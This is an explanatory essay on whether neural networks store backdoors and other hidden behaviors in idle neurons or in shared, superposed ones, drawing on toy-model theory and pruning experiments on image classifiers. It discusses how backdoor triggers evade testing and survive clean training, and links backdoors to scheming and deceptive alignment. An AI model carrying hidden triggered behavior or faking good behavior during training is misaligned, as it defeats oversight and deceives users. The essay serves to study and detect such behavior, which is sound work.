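# Superposition and spare capacity: two accounts of where neural networks store hidden behaviors

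## The two accounts and what each predicts

A neural network can have a hidden behavior that appears only under rare conditions and that ordinary testing does not reveal. For example, a language model might write sound code unless a particular phrase appears in the docstring, the short note at the top of a function that explains what the function does. When the phrase is there, the model writes insecure code. In an example from *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), the code disables the check that a server's security certificate is genuine. Someone planted this behavior by adding doctored examples to the training data, which makes it a backdoor, and the phrase that sets it off is the trigger. A tester who does not know the phrase will almost certainly never type it. Further training on clean data may not remove the backdoor. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026)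 cites work in which poisoned models kept their backdoors through such training, and it studies similar weaknesses in models that nobody tampered with.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model's weights as large tables of numbers, and a backdoor as a learned conditional instruction stored in those tables. The same tables hold everything else the model can do. The spare-capacity account places the backdoor in neurons that ordinary inputs leave idle. According to the superposition account, features share neurons, so the backdoor overlaps with the rest of what the model does and disturbs it. Which account is right bears on whether deleting rarely active neurons makes a network safer, and on whether a hidden behavior impairs the network's other abilities at all.

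### Neurons, features and the residual stream

A neuron multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The output is called the neuron's activation. With the ReLU, a very common activation function, it is max(0, w·x + b), where x is the incoming numbers, w the weights and b the bias. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), a study of how to remove backdoors from image and speech classifiers, calls a neuron dormant when its output is exactly zero. Work on language models needs a looser definition, in which a neuron is dormant if it is inactive on ordinary inputs or if suppressing it barely changes the model's outputs on them. A dormant neuron may still matter on other inputs. A dead neuron contributes almost nothing on any input tested, and each study sets its own threshold.

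Most current language models are transformers. For every token (a word or a piece of one), a transformer carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, through a stack of blocks. Each block adds the outputs of an attention layer and an MLP layer to this stream. The attention layer consists of parallel units, called heads, that bring in information from other tokens. The MLP layer, also known as the feed-forward layer, works on each token separately. It computes neuron activations from the stream and converts these into an output the same length as the stream. Researchers who count idle neurons in a language model are counting the neurons in its MLP layers.

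A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this variable holds a password". If a layer has 4,000 neurons, their activations are the coordinates of a point in a 4,000-dimensional space, with one axis per neuron. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in which this point moves when the property is present. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) represents the joint effect of two features as x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the strengths of the features and W₁ and W₂ are their directions. A feature's direction may lie along one axis, so that a single neuron represents it, or it may combine hundreds of axes.

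Individual axes are meaningful only where an activation function acts on each coordinate separately. The residual stream has no such function. One could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and have the same model with different coordinates. Looking for idle neurons in the residual stream therefore makes no sense, but one can still look for unused directions.

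Triggers also behave like features, and unlike passwords, they don't always have to be exact. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often set off the backdoor, and that in some models a single token from the trigger was enough.

### The accounts in their strongest forms

Liu and colleagues infer from the success of backdoor attacks that the attacked networks have spare learning capacity. They cite the observation, first made by Gu and colleagues, that triggered inputs activate neurons that stay dormant on clean inputs. In its strongest form, the spare-capacity account holds that the ordinary task does not need all the network's neurons. The leftover neurons stay silent on ordinary inputs, and they come to hold the hidden behavior, including both the recognition of the trigger and the production of the response. Ordinary performance does not suffer, because a silent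 neuron contributes nothing to the output. Training on clean inputs cannot change the behavior, because gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts each weight to reduce the error) changes only the weights of neurons that at least one training input activates. Deleting the silent neurons also removes the behavior.

In the superposition account, networks represent more features than a layer has dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. This is possible because a space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature slightly shifts the reading of every feature whose direction overlaps with its own. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and found that they used superposition despite this interference when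 features were sparse, or rarely active. In the strongest form of the account, real networks have no unused neurons, so a new feature has to overlap with old ones, and every added behavior disturbs the rest. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes a limit on the total capacity of all features, which cannot exceed the number of dimensions, so giving one feature more capacity leaves less for the others.

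A backdoor whose trigger occurs in one document in a million disturbs other features only in those rare documents. Ordinary features are active all the time and slightly disturb how the network reads the trigger, but a network can filter out small disturbances with a threshold. So even the strongest form of the superposition account predicts only that a backdoor causes some disturbance, not necessarily a large one. Elhage and colleagues also warn that it is very unclear what carries over from their toy networks to real ones.

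Under both accounts, a hidden behavior is something extra that the network must store somewhere. Recent work on language models suggests that much of it may already be there. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, studied models in which a three-word Latin phrase switches the output from English to French or German. They found that the attention heads that process the phrase substantially overlap with the heads that set the output language in ordinary text. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, describe this as a "hijack", in which the trigger redirects existing machinery instead of forming an isolated module. This is reuse, where a hidden behavior is a small switch that redirects abilities the network already has. The insecure-code backdoor is a natural candidate, since the training data of a model trained on a great deal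 of public code surely includes examples of disabled certificate checks. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way.

Reuse greatly narrows the dispute between the other two accounts but does not settle it, because the switch still has to be stored in either idle neurons or shared ones.

### Four meanings of "spare"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "spare", which can mean idle neurons, redundant weights, unused directions in activation space, or slack in the training loss.

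In the spare-capacity account, "spare capacity" has to mean idle neurons. Redundant weights, which one could remove or merge without changing what the network does, can belong to neurons that fire constantly. Engineers have long exploited both idle neurons and redundant weights. Liu and colleagues note that earlier research, which pruned networks only to make them more efficient, had already found that a significant fraction of neurons can be removed without loss of accuracy.

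Unused directions are harder to measure, and the published results disagree. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) examines a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. It reports an effective rank (roughly, the number of directions that carry real variation) of about 60% of the available dimensions for attention outputs and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream, which makes the residual stream look nearly full. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026), using a different measure and different inputs, finds it nearly empty. Outside the few directions closest to the model's predictions, the remaining thousands of dimensions have an effective dimensionality of only 33 to 65, depending on the model. The two widest models, with 8,192 dimensions each, measure 36.0 and 42.5, while the two narrowest, with 2,880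 each, are at the top of the range. This suggests that wider models don't use their extra dimensions.

Later training can use this spare capacity. *ReasonCACHE* (2026) describes a method that teaches a model to reason by adding learned vectors, called prefixes, without changing its weights. In the model's final layer, most attention heads had 90% of the variance of their value vectors (the content a head passes on) in less than half of the available dimensions. The prefixes had 80% of their mass outside the directions that the base model mainly used.

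But all these measurements count variance, and a feature that is active once in a million tokens adds almost none. A direction that looks empty may therefore already hold the kind of rare behavior at issue.

In *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether AI systems might fake good behavior during training, Carlsmith (2023) uses "slack" to mean how far training tolerates performance below the maximum. Slack in this sense is a property of training and has no location in the network. When slack is low, training pushes hard toward the highest reward, and even small inefficiencies that would survive under high slack count against a model. Carlsmith admits that he cannot make the idea much more precise, and he guesses that pre-training on text currently leaves less slack than the later reinforcement learning.

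A network can have no idle neurons and still have every other kind of spare capacity. Suppose two neurons are never idle but always fire in lockstep. One could do the work of both, so some of their weights are redundant. Their joint activity lies on a line in a plane, so the difference between their outputs is an unused direction. A backdoor could use that difference without activating any dormant neurons. Liu and colleagues make a related point about the ReLU, which lets a network encode a backdoor in how strongly a neuron fires instead of in which neurons fire. If encoding the backdoor this way slightly reduces accuracy, slack in training may allow it to persist.

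The accounts are therefore not strict opposites. Every neuron can be in use while a hidden behavior requires almost no extra capacity. Neurons that respond to several unrelated features also don't prove that the network has run out of capacity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) discusses work by Lecomte and colleagues, who found that such neurons arise even when every feature could have had its own direction. This happens because random initial weights start several features on the same neuron by chance, and training can leave them there.

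For the spare-capacity account, it matters whether idle neurons are merely unused or the network keeps them in reserve for later behaviors. Idleness alone does not support the second, much stronger claim. A ReLU neuron that no training input activates receives no updates, so it can simply stay idle, and nothing in an ordinary training loss rewards capacity that the training data never use. A backdoor that moves into idle neurons shows only that they were available. Evidence for a reserve would be, for example, idle neurons that persist as the task gets harder, or that reappear after someone removes them and resumes training.

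### Predictions

The table sets out what each account, taken at full strength, leads one to expect, with reuse alongside.

| Test | Spare capacity | Superposition | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the neurons that are idle on ordinary inputs | The hidden behavior disappears and ordinary accuracy holds | The hidden behavior survives; cuts deep enough to remove it also damage ordinary performance | The redirected ability survives; the behavior fails only if the switch sat in the removed neurons |
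| See which neurons fire on the trigger | Neurons that are silent on ordinary inputs | Neurons that ordinary inputs also use, in an unusual combination | Those that normally serve the redirected ability, plus a small detector |
| Train further on clean data | The behavior persists, since idle neurons get no updates | The behavior tends to erode, since shared weights move | The ability persists; the fate of the switch depends on where it sits |
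| Make the network fuller or narrower | No cost until the idle neurons run out, then a sharp rise | A cost that climbs steadily as directions crowd together | A small cost throughout, unless the network lacks the ability |

These tests are not equally informative. If a hidden behavior survives clean training, that is weak evidence that it is stored in idle neurons, because training may also do little to correct a direction that clean data never activate, even when the neurons it runs through are busy. Checking which neurons fire is a more direct test, but Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the training can make clean and backdoored behavior share the same neurons. Sharing in a deliberately backdoored network may therefore reflect the attacker's design and be poor evidence of what training does without interference. The result of removing idle neurons depends on the inputs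 used to identify them, since a neuron that looks useless on a narrow sample may serve some rare but legitimate input.

The size test most directly measures how much a hidden behavior interferes with the rest of the network, but it needs small or heavily loaded networks. In a wide network, a rare trigger may cause so little interference that the steady climb predicted by superposition looks the same as the flat line predicted by spare capacity.

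### Backdoors and scheming

A scheming policy performs well in training as a means to gain power later. Carlsmith distinguishes this from merely pretending to be well aligned and from pursuing reward in training for its own sake.

Such a policy would be a hidden behavior, since a schemer behaves well on the tests meant to expose it. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), compares a deceptively aligned model to a backdoored one and a reliably aligned model to the unmodified original. Any clue that training is over corresponds to the backdoor's trigger. The main difference is that an adversary plants a backdoor, whereas ordinary training would have to produce a scheming policy without anyone intending it.

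Backdoors and deceptive alignment also differ in their triggers. A backdoor's trigger can be a fixed phrase, and the neurons that detect the phrase can stay inactive until it appears. ARC points out that the trigger for deceptive alignment depends on the model's careful reasoning about its situation. Carlsmith expects a schemer to need extra reasoning of this sort during training, to work out why good performance serves its goal and to check for chances to defect, possibly reducing its performance significantly. Neurons used for this reasoning would be active on ordinary training inputs, so at least this part of a scheming policy could not be stored in idle neurons.

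## Theory: what one more behavior costs when neurons are shared

Theorists can calculate the disturbance that the superposition account predicts, but only in small networks whose features they choose themselves, because nobody can list all the features of a language model. The calculated disturbance is very small for rare behaviors.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues start from an imagined large network in which every feature has its own neuron, and test whether a smaller layer can hold the same features. Each input is a list of n feature values. A value is zero with probability S and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, so features are sparse when S is close to 1. A matrix W turns this list into m numbers, with m smaller than n. The i-th column of W, written wᵢ, is the direction of feature i. The network then tries to recover the original list with the same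 matrix, a bias b and a ReLU:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training minimizes the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature's error weighted by an importance that the experimenters set.

Before the bias and the ReLU, the readout of feature i equals |wᵢ|²xᵢ plus the sum of (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ over all other features j. The second term is the interference. It is zero when the other features' directions are at right angles to wᵢ or when the other features are zero. The ReLU removes interference that pushes the readout below zero. A slightly negative bias removes small positive interference but also shrinks the signal.

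Without the ReLU, sharing never helps, so the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. When features were dense, the five most important got a dimension each and the other fifteen were not represented. As features became sparser, the network began to represent more of them by placing pairs in opposite directions along one line. The less important features were paired first, but at still higher sparsity even the most important ones shared. In a test with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the space per represented feature stayed at half a dimension over a wide range of sparsity.

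When features are very sparse, most inputs with any active feature have only one. If that feature's direction overlaps negatively with the others, the ReLU sets their readouts to zero, which is correct because those features are inactive. Sharing neurons therefore causes errors mainly when two features are active at once.

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. Each feature is either 0 or 1 and is active with probability p, independently of the other. If the network stores one as +1 and the other as −1, it reads both correctly unless both are active, in which case they cancel and it misses both. This happens with probability p², for a total expected error of 2p². Storing one feature perfectly and always reporting 0 for the other gives an expected error of p. Sharing therefore gives a lower error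 whenever p is below one half, and at p = 0.01 the error is 50 times smaller.

The same calculation applies to a hidden feature and an ordinary one, although their frequencies are very different. Suppose the ordinary feature is active on one input in ten and the hidden feature on one in a million. They coincide on one input in ten million, and the network represents both incorrectly on those inputs. Those inputs are a tenth of the hidden feature's occurrences but only a millionth of the ordinary feature's, so each feature loses that share of its usefulness.

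A network can also drop a feature that becomes too rare. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to represent five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, in two dimensions, and the features formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the other four moved toward it, leaving it less room. When they made it rarer still, the arrangement jumped to two opposite pairs and the rare feature disappeared. A rare feature adds little to the training loss whether the network keeps it or drops it, so a hidden feature lasts only if something in training makes it worth keeping, such as the doctored examples that teach a backdoor.

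### How training divides capacity

Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets. Scherlis and colleagues, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity the feature's capacity:

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The sum includes the feature itself, so Cᵢ is the fraction of the feature's total squared overlap that comes from its overlap with itself. It lies between 0 and 1. Two directions of length one at right angles each have a capacity of 1. At an angle of 60 degrees, their dot product is ½, and each has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼) = 0.8. If they point in opposite directions, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1) = ½.

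Capacity also depends on the features' lengths. If the ordinary feature has length 1 and its opposite partner has length 0.1, the ordinary feature's capacity is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99, and the partner's is about 0.01. The two still add up to the one dimension they share. A feature stored at a tenth of its neighbor's length therefore takes about a hundredth of a dimension from that neighbor, but it needs a more sensitive readout.

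Scherlis and colleagues work out how training should divide a fixed amount of capacity among features. As long as more capacity for a feature always lowers the loss, the best division uses all the capacity available. At the optimum, all features that share dimensions have the same marginal value, meaning that a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount whichever of them received it. A feature gets a full dimension if its marginal value would still be above this level with one, and gets no capacity if its marginal value is below this level even at zero.

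A new feature that takes a small amount of capacity raises the loss on the other features by about that amount times this marginal value. In the toy model, the strong form of the superposition account is therefore right that no capacity is unused, provided there are more useful features than dimensions. But the marginal value can be very low even in a full layer, if the features at the margin barely matter.

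Scherlis and colleagues calculate exactly how dimensions are divided among features in a network that computes a weighted sum of squared features. Whether features share dimensions depends on their kurtosis, a measure of how much a feature's variation comes from rare, large values. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. When kurtosis is 3 or less, each feature gets a full dimension or nothing, apart from a tie at exactly 3. When it is higher, features of middling importance share dimensions. Sparsity raises kurtosis in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability that a feature is active.

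The paper's formulas can be applied to an example with 40,000 features in 4,000 dimensions, where all but one feature are equally important. The features have a kurtosis of 1,000, which corresponds to being active about 0.2% of the time. The remaining feature gets its own dimension if it is at least about 9.8 times as important as the others, and gets no capacity if it is less than about 2% as important. Between those thresholds, it shares dimensions with other features. The model assumes that all features are independent and equally sparse, so it can't directly calculate how much capacity one very rare feature would get among common ones. It does show that a minor feature gets a small part of a dimension across a wide range of importance.

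### A worked example

Suppose every feature in a layer of 4,096 dimensions has a random direction of length one. The overlap between two of these directions averages zero, and its square averages 1/4,096, so a typical overlap is about 1/64 in size.

When a hidden feature is active at strength 1, it shifts the readout of any other given feature by the overlap between the two, which adds a squared error of 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ on average. If the hidden feature is active on only one input in a million, the mean squared error it adds over all inputs is a millionth of this, about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. The same feature would add the full 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ if it were active on every input.

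Ordinary features interfere with the hidden feature much more than it interferes with them. Suppose 100 ordinary features are active at strength 1. Each adds a random overlap to the hidden feature's readout, so the noise has a variance of 100/4,096 and a standard deviation of about 0.156. If the network acts on the hidden feature only when its readout exceeds 0.8, a false alarm requires noise above 5.12 standard deviations. If the noise is normally distributed, the probability is about 1.5 in ten million.

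The same threshold also misses about one in ten real triggers. A hidden feature of strength 1 gives a readout of 1 plus noise, and the noise sometimes pushes the readout below 0.8. Lowering the threshold or representing the hidden feature more strongly can prevent these misses.

| Strength of hidden feature | Threshold | False alarms | Missed triggers | Mean squared error added to another readout |
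|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.5 in 10 million | 1 in 10 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 1 | 0.5 | 7 in 10,000 | 7 in 10,000 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 2 | 1.0 | 8 in 100 billion | 8 in 100 billion | 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

With a threshold of 0.5 and a trigger that occurs once in a million inputs, ordinary features would set off the hidden behavior nearly 700 times for every real trigger, and routine testing would find it quickly. Doubling the strength solves this problem and quadruples the added error, which is still under one part in a billion. False alarms from ordinary features are therefore a much greater risk to the behavior's secrecy than the added error is to ordinary performance.

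Any added behavior therefore causes interference, but how much depends on how often the behavior's features are active. A feature that is always active causes a million times as much interference as one that is active once in a million inputs.

### What the example assumes

The example assumes random directions, independent features and noise that follows a bell curve. The sum of 100 small independent overlaps nearly follows a bell curve, but a false alarm at 5.12 standard deviations lies far out in the tail, where the approximation is weakest. The figure of 1.5 in ten million is therefore accurate to an order of magnitude at best.

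Trained directions also depend on which features occur together, so they are not random. Elhage and colleagues found that their networks placed features that tend to occur together at right angles where space allowed. When space ran short, these features moved closer together, and in the tightest cases they merged into a single direction. Features that never occur together tended to point in opposite directions. A trigger phrase in a docstring always appears alongside features of code and documentation, so the hidden feature should be roughly at right angles to those. It can share a line with features of recipes or sports reports with almost no interference, because they never occur together.

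Correlation can also make interference much worse. The overlaps of independent features mostly cancel, so 100 of them produce noise of only 0.16. If 100 features that usually occur together each overlapped with the hidden direction by 1/64, all with the same sign, they would add up to 1.56, almost twice the threshold. An ordinary document on a subject that activates these features together would then trigger the behavior every time.

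An adversary can search for such combinations. Elhage and colleagues built small input changes that exploit interference and found that, as superposition formed, their toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to them. Ruling out every bad combination takes many more dimensions than making bad combinations unlikely. Shi and colleagues report a result by Garg and colleagues that, when a network reads features with a single linear map, the number of dimensions must grow almost with the square of k to keep the error small for every possible set of k active features. In the random example, by contrast, the variance of the noise grows only in proportion to k.

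More elaborate decoders need fewer dimensions. In compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that studies how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. Its algorithms are more powerful than one matrix and a ReLU. Elhage and colleagues point out that its limits therefore also cap how much superposition their toy model can achieve.

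### Computing with shared neurons

So far the network has only had to return the values it was given, but a backdoor has to compute with them. For example, it may have to combine "the phrase is present" with "the user wants code" and change what the model writes.

Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 ReLU neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. This normally takes two neurons per feature, one for positive values and one for negative values. When the features were sparse enough, the network computed absolute values for more features than it had neurons. Some neurons were shared by features that interfered with each other unequally. With input weights of 2 and −½ and output weights of ½ and 2, for example, one unit of the first feature adds 4 to the second feature's output, while one unit of the second adds only ¼ to the first's. Another neuron then suppresses the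 second output whenever the first feature would wrongly raise it. A network could therefore keep interference low for its important features and concentrate the errors in a minor one.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, studied the limits of this. Their main task is to compute a given list of m logical ANDs, each of which is true when two particular input features are both active. The network must be able to compute any such list, using different parameters for each. They get a lower bound on the number of parameter bits by counting. B bits of parameters have at most 2^B settings, so the network can compute at most 2^B different functions. Distinguishing all the possible ordered lists of m ANDs takes on the order of m log m bits.

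A network with a fixed number of layers of n neurons each has about n² parameters. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, computing m features therefore requires n to be at least on the order of √(m log m). Equivalently, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. Storing m features takes far fewer neurons, perhaps only about log m. The bound on computation holds even if the network gives wrong answers on any fixed share of the inputs below one half.

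Adler and Shavit also designed a network that nearly reaches the bound, with about √m · log m neurons. It assigns each AND a random set of neurons, and these sets overlap. Both inputs of the AND feed every neuron in its set, and a bias of −1 keeps a neuron silent unless both are active. Averaging over the set dilutes the stray activity from overlapping ANDs, and a threshold removes what remains. Because the result is exact, errors don't build up when many such computations are chained.

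Their proofs cover only true-or-false features, and the basic construction allows just two active inputs at a time. Allowing v active inputs multiplies the number of neurons by roughly v·2^v·log m. For the 100 active features in the worked example, this factor exceeds 10³², so the construction is not useful for a layer with that many active features.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, studied a network that has to compute the AND of every possible pair of features. The naive approach uses one neuron per pair. In their construction, each neuron connects to a random subset of the features and fires when at least two of them are active. The average of the neurons connected to both features in a pair indicates whether both are active. Other active features cause some false firing, but averaging keeps the resulting error small when few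 features are active. They prove that about √m neurons are enough for m input features that are themselves in superposition, ignoring logarithmic factors, although the abstract gives the larger figure of m^(2/3).

Shi and colleagues explain that this result is compatible with Adler and Shavit's bound, even though √m neurons now produce about m²/2 outputs, because the tasks differ. The bound counts the bits needed to specify which ANDs the network should compute and in what order. Computing every pair is one fixed function, so there is no selection to specify.

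Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features readable, with an error that shrinks as the layer widens. A conjunction such as "this phrase and a request for code" may therefore be available before any training on the backdoor. The network still has to pick it out and act on it. A million features form about 500 billion pairs, so specifying one pair takes at least 39 bits of information. A few weights could in principle hold that much, but gradient descent will probably use more. Shi and colleagues add that being able to read an AND from a layer does not show that the network uses it.

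A realistic behavior involves several steps, and small errors can grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues insert layers between steps to reduce these errors. On all but a negligible share of inputs, a network of width d can then imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, so long as few features are active at any stage. The network needs twice as many layers as the circuit.

### Many small circuits in one network

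Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, stored whole networks in a single set of parameters and retrieved them one at a time. Each network could be trained for thousands of steps without significantly interfering with the others. A backdoor that changes much of a model's behavior resembles a second model stored this way, and the trigger selects which model runs.

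Bushnaq and Mendel (2024), in *Circuits in Superposition*, worked out how many small networks fit into a large one. According to their analysis, the limit depends on the small networks' total number of parameters, not their number of neurons. A large network can therefore hold small networks that together have more neurons than it does.

According to an August 2025 correction note on the original post, some of the mathematics was wrong but the main conclusions barely changed. The sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, explains that errors grew too large over multiple layers, and it repairs the construction.

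*Rotations in Superposition* tested the framework with hand-coded weights. According to a comment under the post, the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004, where T is the number of small circuits, d their width and D the width of the large network. The circuits together can then have only about 0.4% as many weights as the large network. They have more neurons in total than the large network only if Td exceeds D, which under this limit requires D to be more than 250 times d. According to the same comment, networks small enough to run on a laptop allow little superposition.

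Sharing neurons works best when only one circuit runs at a time. A forum post by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim reports that a network Gibson (2025) designed by hand for this case has zero error. A backdoor comes close to this case if it replaces ordinary behavior, but not if it has to work alongside it, for example by writing otherwise good code with one flaw.

### Does training find these solutions?

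All these constructions show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that gradient descent finds them. The main test case for that question has become a toy model called compressed computation. Braun and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that computes 50 of them perfectly and ignores the rest, which they took as evidence that it computed more functions than it had neurons.

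Bhagat and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the setup. The network had a connection that bypassed the neurons and a fixed random matrix that encoded the features. Together, these required the network to output a small linear mixture of all the features in addition to the ReLU of each one. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixture, the advantage vanished, even in a network that had first trained with it and then trained further without it. Their curves come from single runs without error bars, and their hand-built explanation reproduces the shape of the effect but doesn't reach the trained network's loss. Still, the disappearance of the advantage is hard to reconcile with the original reading.

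Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the mixture and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the features and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error (the L⁴ loss), it handled all of them about equally well. One error of size 1 adds as much to the squared loss as a hundred errors of size 0.1. In the L⁴ loss, the hundred small errors together add only a hundredth as much as the large one, so the network can lower its loss by spreading the error over many features.

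In the resulting network, each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Copying one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons made the network output the second feature in every pair tested. Replacing the learned weights with hand-designed codes of the same form raised the loss to only about 1.1 to 1.2 times its original value. These results are good evidence that the network computes with shared neurons, although its outputs are about a fifth too small on average.

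*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) treats the dispute as one about how a trained network reads its features back. For hidden behaviors, the choice of loss seems more important. In a toy network, training with one loss dropped half of the computations, while training with another kept them all in shared neurons. Language models train on neither loss, so the result does not apply to them directly. But it suggests that whether a network keeps a rare computation depends on how heavily the loss weighs rare but large errors. Failing to produce the planted response on a doctored example is such an error.

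Other small networks learn shared computation. Adler and Shavit cite later work in which ordinary training produced the same overlapping sets of neurons that they had designed by hand. But a trained network may be far from the theoretical limits. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained networks on a toy version of the every-pair task. These networks used many more parameters than the theory requires, because the experiment was designed to limit only the number of neurons.

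### What the bounds imply for a policy made of many features

A policy uses many features, and those that are active more often add more error to other readouts. Suppose a policy adds 1,000 features to the worked example's layer, each active once in a million inputs. Together they add a mean squared error of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to any other readout. Ten features that are active on every input add about 2.4 × 10⁻³, ten thousand times as much.

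Those ten features add a tenth to the variance of the noise from the 100 ordinary features. When the threshold is far out in the tail, even a small increase in variance raises the false alarm rate a lot. At a threshold of 0.8, the rate rises from about 1.5 to about 5.3 in ten million, roughly three and a half times as high. If a policy has to monitor the situation constantly, the monitoring will probably account for nearly all the interference.

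Besides causing interference, an added computation needs parameters to specify it, and these take up space even if the computation never runs. Adler and Shavit's bound concerns these parameters. Near the limit it sets, m features need on the order of m log m bits, so one more feature needs on the order of log m more bits, however rarely it is active.

The unknown constants cancel when we calculate only proportional increases. Suppose a layer near the ceiling computes a million features and a policy adds 1,000 more. The layer then needs about 0.1% more parameters but only about 0.05% more neurons, because the number of neurons grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. Each extra feature therefore requires fewer additional neurons in a larger layer, but almost the same number of bits. These proportions assume that the added features are as hard to specify as arbitrary ANDs.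 A policy that mostly reuses existing features would need fewer additional parameters and neurons.

The upper limit on features is n²/log n times an unknown constant, so the formula alone can't give an absolute figure. For 4,096 neurons, n²/log n is about 1.4 million with base-2 logarithms. A constant of 0.1 would make the limit 140,000 features, and a constant of 10 would make it 14 million.

The hidden terms can matter a lot, even in Hänni and colleagues' simplest construction, where each input has its own neuron. Its width grows as the eighth power of log m, which for large m is far slower than the number of pairs. With the constant set to 1, Shi and colleagues calculate a width of about 25 billion neurons for a million features, compared with 500 billion with one neuron per pair. For 10,000 features, the same formula gives almost a billion neurons, about 20 times the 50 million needed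 with one neuron per pair.

The bounds also don't determine how many extra neurons or parameters one more behavior requires in a layer that is far below its maximum capacity. Such a layer could take on thousands more computations without any more of either, even if every neuron is already in use.

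## Pruning experiments on image classifiers

The spare-capacity account comes from work on small image networks, in which researchers could compare every neuron's activity with and without the trigger. Removing idle neurons disabled backdoors in several of these networks. But the researchers who showed this also built backdoors that did not need idle neurons.

### Neurons that fire only on the trigger

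Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained networks on clean images mixed with images that had a trigger and a wrong label. One network read handwritten digits, and its trigger was a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in a corner that is dark in every clean image. In one version, the trigger made the network report each digit as the next one up. This network misread 0.48% of clean images, compared with 0.50% for a network trained only on clean images, and reported the next digit up on more than 99% of triggered images.

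These were convolutional networks, in which each layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, over the image. Each filter produces a map of activations, called a channel, and the pruning studies mostly count a whole channel as one neuron. In the digit network, some first-layer filters appeared to detect only the trigger.

A larger network, which detected traffic signs in photographs, had no such filters in its first layer. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, and it appeared in the photographs at many sizes and angles. Gu and colleagues suggest that the network therefore built up its trigger detector over several layers. In the last convolutional layer, they found three groups of neurons that were active, on average, only when the trigger was present. The trigger left the other neurons' average activations unchanged.

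Another of their experiments suggests that clean images also affected these neurons. Gu and colleagues multiplied the neurons' input weights by up to 100, then retrained the network's final layers on clean Swedish signs. As they expected, accuracy on triggered images fell, from 61.6% without amplification to 30.8% at a factor of 100. But accuracy on clean images also fell, from 74.9% to 59.4%. Some clean images must have activated the neurons weakly or brought them close to firing, because amplification would have had no effect on clean images that left the neurons far below their firing threshold.

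### Three phases of pruning

Removing idle neurons would let a defender disable a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Liu and colleagues tested this on three networks:

- A face recognizer for 1,283 people identified anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person.
- A speech recognizer for spoken digits, which used an image-recognition architecture, reported the next digit up when it heard a certain noise pattern.
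- A traffic-sign detector put a sign with a Post-it note on it into a random wrong category.

For the first two, an attack succeeded when the network gave the planted answer. For the signs, Liu and colleagues measured the share of clean accuracy lost when the trigger was present, so any wrong answer counted as a success.

They ran clean validation inputs through each network and recorded every neuron's average activation. They then removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and tracked clean accuracy and attack success. They pruned only the last convolutional layer, because later layers encode features more sparsely and pruning there has a larger effect.

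Pruning went through roughly three phases. It first removed neurons that neither clean nor triggered inputs activated, and nothing changed. It then removed neurons that only triggered inputs activated, and attack success dropped sharply while clean accuracy held. Finally, it removed neurons that clean inputs activated, and clean accuracy fell.

The backdoors failed once pruning had removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons, depending on the network, and clean accuracy was still close to its original level. A defender can't see when the backdoor fails, so Liu and colleagues also tested a rule that stops pruning when clean accuracy has dropped by more than 4%. Under this rule, attack success fell from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for signs.

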